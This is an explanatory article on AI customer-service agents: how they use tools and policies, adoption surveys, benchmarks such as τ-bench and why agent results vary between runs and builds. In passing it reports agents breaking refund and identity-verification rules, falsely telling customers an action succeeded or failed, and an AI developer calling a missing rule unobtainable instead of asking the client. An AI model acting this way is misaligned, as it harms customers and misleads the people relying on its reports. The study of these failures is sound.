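# AI customer-service agents: why their reliability varies, and whether customers know they are talking to one

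## What an AI customer-service agent consists of

An AI customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers and can look up or change the company's records through software tools. A language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies use these agents in support chats, email tickets and phone calls to move bookings, arrange returns and explain bills.

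The same model can work well for customers at one company and badly at another, and a single agent can give two people different answers to the same request. Some customers also don't realise they are dealing with a machine. Following one request from start to finish shows where the differences in service can come from.

### One cancellation, step by step

A customer asks a fictional airline to cancel a flight and refund the money. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), who were working at Sierra, a company that sells AI agents, invented the airline in *τ-bench* to test such agents. Its rules are simpler than a real airline's but have the same structure.

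The agent first has to identify the customer. At this airline, it must obtain a user ID, a reservation number and a reason for cancelling. The same researchers also invented an online shop with a stricter rule. There, the agent must look up the account by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given a user ID.

The model next looks up the booking. It has no direct access to the airline's database, so it writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function and its inputs, here "get reservation details" and the reservation number. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Suppose it is now 3 p.m. and the result shows a basic-economy ticket that the customer bought at 6 p.m. yesterday.

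The agent also needs the policy, the company's written rules on what it may do for a customer. This airline lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline itself has cancelled the flight. Outside those cases, business-class passengers can still cancel, but economy passengers need travel insurance and a reason it covers, such as illness or weather. Loyalty status makes no difference. In τ-bench, the whole policy is in the model's instructions from the start. A real company often has too many pages for that, so its agent includes a search step (retrieval) that finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model. If the search returns last year's refund page, the model can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer.

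The booking is 21 hours old, so the customer may cancel. Four hours later, the agent would have to refuse the same request unless the customer had insurance.

The policy also requires the agent to list what it is about to do and get an explicit yes from the customer before calling the cancellation tool, which changes the record in the database. The agent then replies that the refund will arrive in five to seven business days. If it sends this reply without calling the tool, the customer will think the flight booking is cancelled when it is not.

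If the customer has already flown one leg of the trip, the agent cannot cancel the rest and has to hand the customer over to a human. The policy reserves handover for requests the agent is unable to carry out. If a request breaks the rules, the agent should refuse it instead.

The cancellation tool does not check the 24-hour rule. The policy text includes a warning about this, because a model that misreads a date can cancel a ticket against the rules and the software will not block it. The code enforces other rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Whoever sets up an agent therefore decides which rules the software enforces and which depend on the model's interpretation.

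### Who controls which part

An agent usually involves three parties. A laboratory trains the model, a vendor sells the agent, and a company, called the deployer, uses it to serve customers. The build is everything in the agent other than the model.

| Part | What it does in the cancellation | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the conversation and produces the next message or tool call | The laboratory trains it; the vendor or deployer picks the model and version |
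| Instructions | Set the tone and the order of steps | The vendor supplies a template; the deployer edits it |
| Policy text | States the 24-hour rule and its exceptions | Deployer |
| Knowledge base | Holds the help pages that the agent searches | The deployer writes the pages; the vendor's software searches them |
| Tools | Look up the booking, cancel it, transfer the customer | The deployer owns the records; vendor or deployer writes the connection |
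| Checks | Block an action that the rules forbid | Vendor, deployer or both |
| Handover rules | Settle when a person takes over | Deployer |

The division is looser in practice. A large company may act as its own vendor by writing its own agent. A wrong answer about a refund can come from the model misreading something, from the vendor's search software or from a page the deployer forgot to update, and the customer sees the same answer in each case.

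Older systems worked differently. For a phone menu or a scripted chatbot, somebody draws a tree of questions and answers in advance, and the customer moves through it by pressing keys or typing words that the program recognises. The same choices lead to the same place every time. The refund rule is a branch in the program, so a customer who arrives an hour too late cannot argue a way onto it. But a customer whose problem nobody foresaw gets nowhere at all. A language-model agent accepts the request in almost any wording and can combine steps that nobody laid out beforehand. In exchange the company loses the guarantee: unless it puts the rule into code, the rule is a sentence that the model has to apply correctly in each new conversation. (On the phone, the agent needs speech recognition and speech synthesis around the text model, or a single model that works directly with audio.)

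### How widely companies use them

Official statistics seldom separate the new agents from the old chatbots. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on answers from 9,251 businesses in April and early May 2026, has the closest figure. It found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, and that 28.2% of those users had "virtual agents or chat bots". Multiplying the two gives about 5% of all businesses, up from about 3% a year earlier. The same calculation gives about 14% for businesses with 100 or more employees. The category could include scripted bots that respondents considered AI, as well as bots that only staff use.

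A survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, reported by the Western Standard, points to an even lower figure. In the survey, 16% of businesses used AI, and 15% of those used it for customer service, including chatbots, which is a little over 2% of all the businesses surveyed.

The US Census Bureau now asks firms about their use of AI in any business function, and its latest supplement covers 15 functions, including customer service (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to a survey that roughly one business in ten answered, and found that 18% of firms used AI. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Since customer service was not in the top three, at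 most 41% of adopters, or about 7% of all firms, used AI for it. That upper limit includes firms whose human staff draft replies with AI.

European figures are less useful because they count AI of any kind. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that around 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using at least one AI technology in June 2026. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, in The Brussels Times, reported Eurostat's figure of 20% for 2025.

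Surveys of people who run customer service give much higher numbers. In Salesforce's *State of Service*, 66% of service organisations said they use "agentic AI", up from 39% a year before. Salesforce sells such agents. The consultancy behind Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026) asked more than 550 customer-service leaders, all at companies with at least 250 employees, and 54% reported using AI. In its previous survey the figure was 95%. Roland Berger puts the drop down largely to a narrower idea of what counts as AI, though it adds that companies also ended some pilots that saved little money or would not scale. If a change in what people mean by a word can take tens of points off a result, the 66% deserves some caution too. Roland Berger's narrower categories are probably more informative: 39% had conversational self-service and 17% had service that runs from end to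 end without a person. (The study's wording leaves it unclear whether those are shares of all respondents or only of the AI users.)

A small minority of all businesses seem to run a customer-facing agent, compared with a much larger share of big companies with service departments. Big companies adopt AI more often and also have more customers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting by employment raises the American figure from 18% to 32%. The share of customers who encounter an agent is therefore probably well above the share of companies that run one, but none of these surveys measures it, because they count companies rather than conversations.

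### How researchers test an agent

A company cannot easily tell from its live chats how often its agent does the right thing, because nobody has written down the right answer for each chat. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the companies and their customers. Their airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 test tasks, and their shop has 115 tasks. In each task, a second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent never sees.

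One brief describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the only correct outcome is for the agent to process the bottle's return and refund her credit card.

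When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program makes two comparisons. It checks whether the final database is identical to the one correct final database, and whether the agent's messages contain the facts that the customer asked for, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the grade is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

The agent may reach the correct result by any route and in any words. Warmth and clarity earn no credit, and a well-written conversation that ends with the wrong item refunded scores zero. This scoring is fair only if each brief allows just one correct result, so the researchers rewrote the briefs until they did. They ran every shop task more than 40 times with one model and inspected the tasks it rarely or never passed.

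The method misses some failures. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm has broken the policy, but it passes because the database looks the same, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. When the correct outcome is a refusal, the database should stay as it was, but an agent that got confused and did nothing would leave it unchanged too.

The simulated customer is another weak point. Yao and colleagues read samples of failed airline conversations, 50 for each of four ways of simulating the customer, and attributed only 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses the same test, argues that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. Both can be true, because a simulated customer can follow its instructions and still behave unlike real customers.

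Later tests keep the basic design of a simulated customer, tools and a policy. τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own, as a real caller might change settings on a phone while the agent waits. *T1-Bench* (2026) extends the design to more kinds of service.

The main score from such a test is pass^1, the average share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on a single attempt. If an agent succeeds at a task c times in n attempts, pass^1 is the mean of c/n over all the tasks. GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 runs, scored 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. These scores are weak evidence about current models, but the gap between them shows how much the set of rules can matter. A stricter score, pass^k, is the chance that the agent gets the same task right on all k attempts.

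Companies that have deployed AI agents usually report containment or resolution instead of pass^1. Containment is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not the agent solved the problem. Resolution is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved. A customer who gives up and closes the chat counts toward containment but not resolution. Neither number can substitute for pass^1. For example, when a customer asks to cancel an hour too late and the agent correctly refuses, the contact counts as contained and would count as a success in a τ-bench-style test, but the customer may well report in a survey that the problem remains unsolved.

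### What people mean when they call an agent inconsistent

An agent given the same booking and the same opening message twice may cancel the booking the first time and refuse the second. This variation between attempts occurs because a model usually picks its words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different tool call.

Agents can also differ in how they are built. Two airlines might rent the same model and have the same refund rule, but one writes the rule into its cancellation tool and the other leaves it in a policy document. Changing the build while keeping the task the same can change an agent's results a lot or hardly at all. The size of that change is the agent's implementation sensitivity.

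Reliability also varies between customers and channels, even when the build is identical. For example, one person may type tidy English into a chat window while another phones from a railway platform.

A customer whose request fails when a friend's identical request succeeds cannot tell why. A researcher can find out, but only by repeating the same request enough times to measure how much the agent's results vary when nothing else changes, before attributing any remaining difference to the agent's build or the caller's accent.

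## Why the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "This booking is", it might give 48% to "eligible" and 46% to "not". The software around the model then picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

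An agent at temperature zero should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A model does a huge number of such additions for each token, and their order can depend on how the server divides the work and how many other people's requests are in the same batch. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding order, server load and the scheduling of calculations as reasons why runs differ even without random draws. The differences are tiny and usually don't affect the answer, but if "eligible" and "not" are almost tied as the next word, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

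Deployers generally can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models run on the provider's default settings, so both random draws and rounding can affect their answers.

### How a small difference grows

The 24-hour rule allows the cancellation described in the previous section. In one run, the model writes that the booking is 21 hours old and asks the customer to confirm. In another, it incorrectly writes "booked yesterday, so the 24-hour window has passed". That sentence becomes part of the model's input for every later token, and the most likely continuations agree with it. So the agent checks for insurance, finds none and refuses to cancel.

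An agent can recover more easily from a mistake when the software returns an error message, as it does for a malformed tool call. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), agents made at least one tool-call error in 32% of conversations. They often then looked up the missing information and repeated the call correctly, which was part of what set the better models apart. Misreading a date doesn't trigger an error message, because the software can't detect the mistake.

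*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured where repeated runs of the same task diverge. The study used 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Six models did each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The study had no simulated customer whose wording could change between runs, so the variation came from the models and the servers running them.

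One of the study's scores compares the order in which two runs call tools. Suppose one run looks up the customer, looks up the booking and cancels it, while another does the same lookups and then transfers the customer to a person. One call out of three differs, so the similarity is 0.67. The average over all pairs of runs was 0.87. A similar score for the inputs agents gave the tools, such as names, dates and search terms, was lower, at 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were identical.

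When runs of the same task differed, they first did so within the first two steps about 60% of the time. Yagubyan takes this as a reason to monitor an agent's opening tool calls, which seems sensible, but the tasks were short. Even the hard ones took three calls on average, so most of the points where runs could differ were near the start.

Agents also succeeded more often when they called tools in a consistent order across runs, completing 90.2% of attempts correctly, against 61.2% when the order varied. This is partly a result of the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent had called all the necessary tools, so skipping one reduced both success and the consistency of the order. Differences in the inputs to tools had no significant relation to success, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That is plausible when one run searches for "Alice" and another for "alice", but it would be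 a mistake to assume the same for refunds, where the input is an amount of money.

Vague requests, which customers often write, lowered the input score. It was 0.52 on four deliberately underspecified tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 on the others.

### Measuring repeated success

An agent's pass^1 does not show whether it fails at the same tasks each time or at different ones. Pass^k, the chance of getting the same task right on all k attempts, does. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes

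pass^k = the mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds on four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.6 to pass^2. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64. This shortcut overestimates on average, and the error can be large when k is close to n. The fraction is correct on average whatever the agent's true success rate.

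*T1-Bench* reports both pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that *all* k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep the one that passes the tests. Pass^k is more relevant to customer service, because a customer who wants a refund usually gets one attempt, and the agent needs to succeed again for the next customer with the same request.

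Two agents can both score 80% on single attempts but differ in consistency. A steady agent solves the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails at the other 20%. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

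If four customers bring the erratic agent the same request, it serves all four correctly less than half the time. Its pass@4 score is still almost perfect, because pass@4 requires only one of the four attempts to succeed.

The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The steady agent gets 1 on every task, including those it always fails. The erratic agent gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on each.

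An agent that always fails a task scores as well on outcome consistency as one that always succeeds, so the measure means little without accuracy beside it. Consistency is still useful to a company, because it can identify the requests a consistent agent can't handle, such as changing the name on a ticket, and send them to staff. When an agent fails erratically, the company has no particular kind of request to redirect.

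Getting nearly the same total when a whole test is repeated does not show which kind of agent it is. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the erratic agent's total would typically move by about 1.3 percentage points between runs, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found standard deviations below 1.3% when it repeated full runs. Variation that small makes models easier to rank, but either kind of agent could produce it.

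### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a good average is not enough. They divide it into four dimensions:

- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds after changes that should make no difference.
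- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is.

Their overall score averages the first three. It leaves safety out, because an average would hide a rare but serious error.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models did airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and reading files. The protocol called for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite every request in five ways that kept all the information but imitated real typing, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. In further runs they injected faults such as time-outs into the tool calls, or changed the tools' format, so that "flight_number"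 became "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

An early preprint miscalculated outcome consistency. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for it, which predates the correction. The study's dashboard now has corrected figures on Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the *Provider* page for Google's models. "Clean" means the 26 airline tasks left after the researchers removed the faulty ones.

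| Model and release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | Accuracy kept after rewording | Calibration | Telling successes from failures (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mar 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Apr 2025 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
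| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The dashboard doesn't list the number of tasks with mixed results, but it can be calculated from the other figures. These fit three runs per task, rather than the five that the paper describes. GPT-5.5's 79.5% success rate matches 62 successes in 78 conversations (three runs of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 conversations (five runs) gives that percentage. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 0.11 for outcome consistency, and a task with the same result every time scores 1. GPT-5.5 must therefore have had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks. Of the other 21, it either solved 18 every time and failed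 3 every time, or solved 19 and failed 2.

The researchers call outcome consistency low across all the models. That description seems fair for an airline's refund desk, since the result of roughly one request in five depended on the attempt. Three runs also miss some of the variation, because an agent that gets a task right 90% of the time will pass all three runs 73% of the time. However, the simulated customer in τ-bench is also a language model, and some of the mixed results may have come from changes in its wording.

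Claude 3 Haiku is by far the weakest model in the table, but it is more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it fails most tasks every time. The researchers also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model varies more between runs because it has more ways of solving a task. In the table, Google's small Flash models are more consistent than its Pro models, but only by a couple of tasks.

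### Rewording the request

A customer who writes "pls cancel my flight, booked yest" should get the same result as one who writes in full sentences. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy when researchers reworded the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 84% of its accuracy, falling from 82% of tasks to about 69%. Claude 3 Haiku also lost no accuracy, but its accuracy was low to begin with. The test had 26 tasks, so differences of a few points could be chance. Because the share of accuracy kept is capped at 100%, chance can push it below that but not above.

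Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading models generally coped fairly well with rewording on the airline tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. They argue that an airline agent has only a few sensible sequences of tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, a slightly different reading can start a completely different search.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks. Its success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on altered ones. As well as being reworded, the altered requests included irrelevant details and had the customer correct something halfway through. That is probably closer to how people write, but it makes the cause of the drop harder to identify. The test was small, with 20 tasks and two runs of each.

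The models did better with technical faults. Most scored close to 1 when tool calls timed out or returned errors, and the researchers remark that it is odd for agents to handle real failures well but have trouble with phrasing. However, the test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, a fault occurs on 20% of calls, and the test software then retries up to three times before returning an error to the agent. By the stated probabilities, only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent.

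### Confidence, and wrong refunds

An agent that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could hand the customer over to a person before doing any damage. Calibration, one of the study's two tests of this ability, compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. An agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. The study found clear improvement in calibration in recent models, especially Anthropic's.

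Some of that improvement seems to reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration. An agent that reports 100% confidence every time gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises when it succeeds more often. Three of the four Gemini models in the table have calibration scores within about two points of their accuracy, which is consistent with reporting nearly 100% confidence every time. GPT-5.5's score of 0.89 is well above its accuracy, so it looks like a real gain in calibration.

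The last column, which matters more for handover, gives the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52, barely better than chance, so a company that told it to hand over whenever it felt unsure would be choosing which customers to hand over almost at random. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents could raise their accuracy on the airline tasks by skipping the ones they were unsure of. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved, and only modestly.

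GPT-4o measured safety by checking the transcripts for broken rules, such as accessing an account without verifying the customer's identity or changing a booking without being asked. This catches violations that leave the database correct, which τ-bench's own grading misses. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

Newer models broke rules far less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke them in 64% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. GPT-5.5's violations were, on average, slightly more severe than the study's medium level. A 2024 model that makes mistakes itself made all of these judgements, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the trend.

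Over the two years, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5% of GAIA tasks right and Gemini 3.1 Pro, eleven months later, got 76.2%, but overall reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

The gain on τ-bench was also uneven. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89, and more than four-fifths of that rise came from predictability. Consistency contributed most of the rest, and robustness did not improve. So the agents' confidence matched their results much better, partly because they were right more often, but their behaviour became only slightly more consistent from one run to the next.

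### Wrong answers in the answer key

The researchers used 26 airline tasks because 24 of the original 50 are faulty, as Cuadron and colleagues showed in 2025. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel a flight in violation of the policy. Some requests are too vague to have one right answer, and others are impossible to fulfill because they refer to dates in the past.

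The faulty tasks had a large effect on scores. One version of GPT-5.2, set to its highest reasoning effort, scored 67.7% on the clean tasks and 51.6% on all 50, which implies about 34% on the faulty ones. Agents lost the point for correctly refusing a forbidden cancellation and gained it for breaking the policy.

The faulty answer keys did not affect every measure in the same way. An agent that correctly refuses the forbidden cancellation every time is marked wrong every time, which counts as perfect consistency. But it also rightly reports that it is confident, and the faulty key makes it look overconfident. Removing the bad tasks therefore improved predictability for nearly every agent but did not reliably change consistency. Bad answer keys, rather than harder rules, probably also explain some of the gap in the original 2024 results, in which GPT-4o scored 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2%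 on the airline tasks.

Newer tests have similar grading problems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic grades with expert judgements on 496 tasks from four tests of tool use, including τ²-bench, and found disagreement on 18.5% of them. On LiveMCPBench, another of the four, repeating the evaluation of the same set-up changed the total score by 18.9 percentage points. So when an agent seems to pass a test one day and fail it the next, it is worth checking the grading before looking for a fault in the agent.

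### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Some of the older text tests now produce few failures to measure. Digital Applied's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists τ²-bench scores for four models from late 2025 and early 2026, which range from 97.9% to 99.3% on the telecom tasks and from 85.3% to 91.9% on the shop tasks. Scores on the airline tasks are lower. The top score on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* leaderboard was 80.0% on 20 November 2026, but it came from GPT-5.1, a model about a year old, so the list may not reflect what the newest models can do.

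This lends some support to an objection that Rabanser and colleagues raise against their own work: a model that is always right is automatically consistent, so enough capability would make separate measures of reliability redundant. The arithmetic supports the objection when accuracy is close to 100%. For an agent with average accuracy a, pass^4 must lie between a⁴ and a. At 80% accuracy, the range is 0.41 to 0.80, with the erratic agent at the bottom and the steady one at the top. At 99.3%, the range is only 0.97 to 0.99, so the difference between the two agents hardly matters.

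Rabanser and colleagues reply in *New Paper* that this argument holds only as accuracy approaches 100%. Models are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, researchers keep writing harder ones, and two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to deploy. They estimate that for high-stakes work without supervision, an agent would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They acknowledge that a straight line through the current trend would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect progress to slow because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before.

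The reply seems right for customer service, at least for now. A company that handled 100,000 requests a month with 99.3% accuracy would still get 700 wrong. High accuracy on one wording of a request also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another, and even perfectly consistent results on the original test wouldn't reveal the difference.

Harder tests still show differences between agents that perform similarly on a single attempt. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites CAR-bench, where leading agents succeeded on all three attempts less than half the time in the hardest category. In the insurance test, correctness dropped by roughly 20% from one attempt to four.

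*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has the largest set of repeated runs, with agents attempting each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks are general workflows rather than customer conversations, but they also involve changing company records.

| Model | Single attempt | At least 1 of 20 | All 20 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | – | 93.9% | 17.6% |
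| GPT-5.6-sol | – | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | – | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 47.5% |

The figures in the last column are slightly too high because they are estimated by raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power. GPT-5.2 actually solved 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 attempts.

Kimi-K3 could complete nearly every task at least once but less than a fifth of them dependably, so it is much like the erratic agent. GPT-6 Astra is closer to the steady one. If it had a 58.3% chance of succeeding on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it solves nearly every time.

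These results complicate the Princeton team's finding that reliability improves slowly. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, success on a single attempt rose by 12 points, while the estimated chance of 20 successes in a row rose by 35 points. Consistency can evidently improve fast, and faster than accuracy, though it did not for every recent model. The usual single-attempt score would not have shown which models improved this way. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ranked fifth on single attempts but second on 20 in a row.

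## How the way an agent is built changes its results

Researchers who compare models usually write one set of policy text, instructions and tools and use it for every model. To measure how much an agent's build affects its results, they would need to vary the build while keeping the customers' requests the same.

*τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems could build customer-service agents from the kinds of records companies keep. The best system's agents scored 23.9% on test conversations, while agents that experts wrote for the same tests scored 82.2%.

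### What the AI developers had to work with

The benchmark has 53 building tasks across four invented companies: an airline, an online shop, a telecom company and a bank. In each task, an AI developer has up to eight hours on a computer without internet access. The developer is a model, such as Claude Opus 5, running in a program that lets it read files and write and test code. The airline and shop come from τ-bench, but the researchers changed every value in the two companies' policies so that a model could not rely on remembered rules.

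No single file contains a company's whole policy. The researchers broke each company's rules into single facts, such as the amount of a fee, and had language models write them into 2,868 records of the kinds a business might keep, including emails, support transcripts, chat logs, screenshots, flowcharts and recordings. For example, one of the bank's fees for using another bank's cash machine appears only in the middle of an email thread. A colleague mentions an earlier draft of 1.5% with no maximum, and a week later a manager settles on 1% of the cash dispensed, up to $2.50. In a chat thread, staff wonder why a tool won't credit the same account twice. One blames a software release, and another is sure the tool resets overnight. The correct rule (one credit per account per conversation, then a 14-day wait) is in the last of 40 replies.

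In 20 of the tasks, some rules are not in any record, and the developer can learn them only by questioning a simulated client, a language model that plays a busy operations manager. Some tasks include a half-working agent to repair or hidden faults in the company's API, the interface through which the agent reads and changes records. Every task also lists the permitted models and sets a budget for the average cost of a conversation.

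Once the developer submits its agent, the researchers run it against simulated customers that the developer has never seen and grade the outcomes much as τ-bench does. The score is

S = max(0, mean task reward − p), where p = max(0, c̄/b − 1)

Here c̄ is the agent's average cost per conversation and b is the budget. An agent that passes 60% of conversations but costs 20% more than the budget scores 40%.

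### Results by company

| Company | Policy facts | Built by Claude Opus 5 | Built by GPT-5.6-sol | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 85 | 55.9% | 49.8% | 82.3% |
| Shop | 119 | 72.8% | 59.2% | 84.0% |
| Telecom | 155 | 48.2% | about 33% | 93.8% |
| Bank | 2,969 | 5.9% | 9.0% | 79.8% |
| All 53 tasks | | 23.9% | 22.0% | 82.2% |

(The telecom figures for GPT-5.6-sol and the reference follow from the paper's other numbers.)

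The overall scores depend heavily on the bank, which accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks. If the four companies counted equally, Claude Opus 5 would score about 46% and the reference about 85%. That gap of about 39 points is still large, but at the shop the gap is only 11 points.

τ^τ-bench attributes the bank's low scores to its complexity. One bank task can draw on as many as 580 facts, several times as many as any other company's entire policy contains. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse on the bank than GPT-5.6-sol, even though its average build took 216 minutes and cost $42, compared with 48 minutes and $18 for GPT-5.6-sol.

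### What the AI developers missed

The largest losses came from policy that the developers never read. On tasks that covered the entire bank, each developer opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files, ran between 22 and 53 text searches, and built the agent from the results. These agents passed one test conversation in 93, regardless of budget. When a customer asked for a card recommendation, one agent replied, "I don't have a verified catalog of Rho-Bank's current credit-card offerings."

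Keyword search suits program code because a function's name appears wherever the program uses it. It can miss a fee rule in an email, which may not contain the word the developer searches for. The developers seem to have treated the two kinds of text differently. When a task came with existing code, they read all of it, but they opened under 5% of the business records.

The developers also rarely questioned the client, who often held around 20 rules that appeared nowhere else. Agents scored 0.16 on average when the developer asked no questions and 0.50 when it asked four or more. This is only a correlation, since a developer that asks more may also read more, and the tasks differ in difficulty. *Hyper-τ-bench*, Sierra's summary of the study, limits the comparison to tasks on which the reference agents scored 95% to 100%. Agents scored 5% on these tasks with no questions, 15% with one and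 25% with two. But only four of the client tasks have reference scores in that range, so with six combinations of model and coding tool, the comparison covers at most 24 builds.

The way an agent is built almost certainly has some effect on its results, because an agent cannot apply a rule that exists only in a manager's head. One developer searched the records three times for a memo about a minimum deposit, called the gap "inherent to the task" and submitted its agent. It could have learned the figure, $2,500, by asking the client one question.

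The developers also noticed some API faults and missed others. All of them noticed when a booking request timed out. The booking goes through in this case, but the confirmation never arrives, so an agent that tries again may book twice. Developers who reported the problem to the client learned to fix it by attaching a unique key to each request and then checking the booking's status. One developer guessed instead and built an agent that told a customer the booking had failed when it had succeeded. None of them noticed that a search returned only the first page of results, with a marker for the next page. An agent with this fault can wrongly tell a customer that a record doesn't exist, and no error message appears.

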